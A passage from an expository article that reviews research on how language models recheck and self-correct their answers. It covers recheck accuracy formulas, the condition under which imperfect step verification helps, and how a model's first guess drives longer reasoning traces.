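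Repeated rechecks have diminishing returns. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the two rates stay the same from one round to the next. In the notation used here, accuracy after *t* rounds is then

a_t = L − (1 − c − s)^t × (L − a), where L = c / (c + s)

L is the accuracy that a model approaches after many rounds, whatever its starting point. With c = 0.1 and s = 0.01, L is 90.9%, and a model that starts at 80% reaches 81.2% after one round and 84.8% after five. With s = 0.05, L is 66.7%, so the same model would get worse with each round.

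Yang and colleagues measured the rates for eight language models and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds of self-correction, and the predictions closely matched the results. But these models saw only the question and their latest answer, whereas a reasoning model sees all its earlier checks and may repeat their mistakes. If so, *c* would fall with each recheck, and later rechecks would add less than the formula predicts. Yang and colleagues leave long reasoning traces for future work.

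### How good a check has to be

A check can be unreliable and still help. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analyze a model that checks every step as it goes. If it rejects a step, it tries again. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the check rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With no limit on the number of attempts, they prove that checking raises accuracy if and only if

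e₋ + e₊ < 1

To see why, consider the steps that pass the check. The share of them that are right is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is higher than μ when the check accepts right steps more often than wrong ones, that is, when 1 − e₋ > e₊. For example, suppose 80% of proposed steps are right, and the check rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 60% of wrong ones. Then 85.7% of the steps it accepts are right. On a ten-step problem, this doubles the chance of getting every step right, from 10.7% to 21.4%. A check that decides by flipping a coin has e₋ + e₊ = 1 and leaves accuracy unchanged.

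The result agrees with the recheck formula. Suppose a model checks its answer once and, if it rejects the answer, solves the problem again with the same chance of success, *a*. Then c = a(1 − e₊) and s = (1 − a)e₋, and the change in accuracy is

a(1 − a)(1 − e₊ − e₋)

This is positive under exactly the same condition. But it assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and a question the model has just failed is probably hard for it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. Yu, Xia and colleagues show that the limit on e₋ becomes stricter if a rejected attempt is a sign that the next one will fail too.

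Rejecting correct steps also takes time. In the ten-step example, the model needs about 12 attempts on average to reach a correct answer. If the check rejected half of the correct steps instead of a tenth, the model would need about 19, and accuracy per step would fall below 80%.

Yu, Xia and colleagues tested the theory by training very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking improved accuracy in most cases, and it helped most when the models rarely rejected correct steps. In multiplication, reinforcement learning then made the models reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, so their checking did not improve overall. The researchers suggest that training favors lenient checks because unnecessary retries use up a limited number of attempts.

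A similar change in large models would help explain why most of their rechecks confirm the existing answer. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because these tiny models don't write ordinary language and were explicitly trained to label steps as right or wrong.

### Conflict with the model's first guess

Rechecking is most worthwhile when the model picks out doubtful answers, but Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) find in *The First Impression Problem* that models often recheck for a poor reason. They propose that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question, and keeps checking if its reasoning leads to a different answer. For instance, when DeepSeek-R1 is asked how many r's are in "strawberry", its first guess is two. It then counts three and rechecks the count repeatedly.

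They measured the guess by making each model answer 64 times without reasoning, then split the questions in half by how far these guesses were from the model's final answer. Across three models and tests of letter counting, logic and competition mathematics, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guesses were further from the final answer.

Hard questions could produce both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues reply that, on a given test, the models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whether the conflict was large or small. The AIME figures are less convincing because conflict there is the numerical distance between the guess and the answer, so questions may land in the high-conflict half just for having large answers.

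Two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B test whether the guess causes the checking. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had stated an answer, which made the text after that point 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder tests. On the 2025 AIME, the model solved three more of the 30 problems. But a model without the question can't reread the conditions or easily start again with another method, so it might write less even if its first guess doesn't cause the checking.

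The other experiment changed the guess but kept the question the same. For each of 1,000 letter-counting questions, the researchers trained the model on 50 statements that gave a right or wrong count, then asked it that question. Control models learned similar statements about other words.

| Guess the training was meant to instill | Tokens, control → trained | Accuracy, control → trained |
|---|---|---|
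| Wrong, on questions with little conflict | 356 → 455 | 89.5% → 83.4% |
| Right, on questions with much conflict | 601 → 412 | 67.0% → 76.6% |

This is the better evidence of cause because both conditions used the same questions. But it covers only one simple task with short traces, and the figures are for whole responses, so some of the change may have come before the first answer.

On letter counting, such conflicts don't reliably show when checking is worthwhile. R1's guesses were right 55.8% of the time and its final answers 99.2%, so when the two disagreed, the guess was nearly always wrong.

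Training on shorter traces did not remove the effect. Dang and colleagues retrained the same model on solutions that ended after the first correct answer and one recheck, much as Chen, Xu and colleagues had done with QwQ. Its letter-counting responses became about half as long. Those with the larger conflict were still 27% longer than the others, down from 31%.
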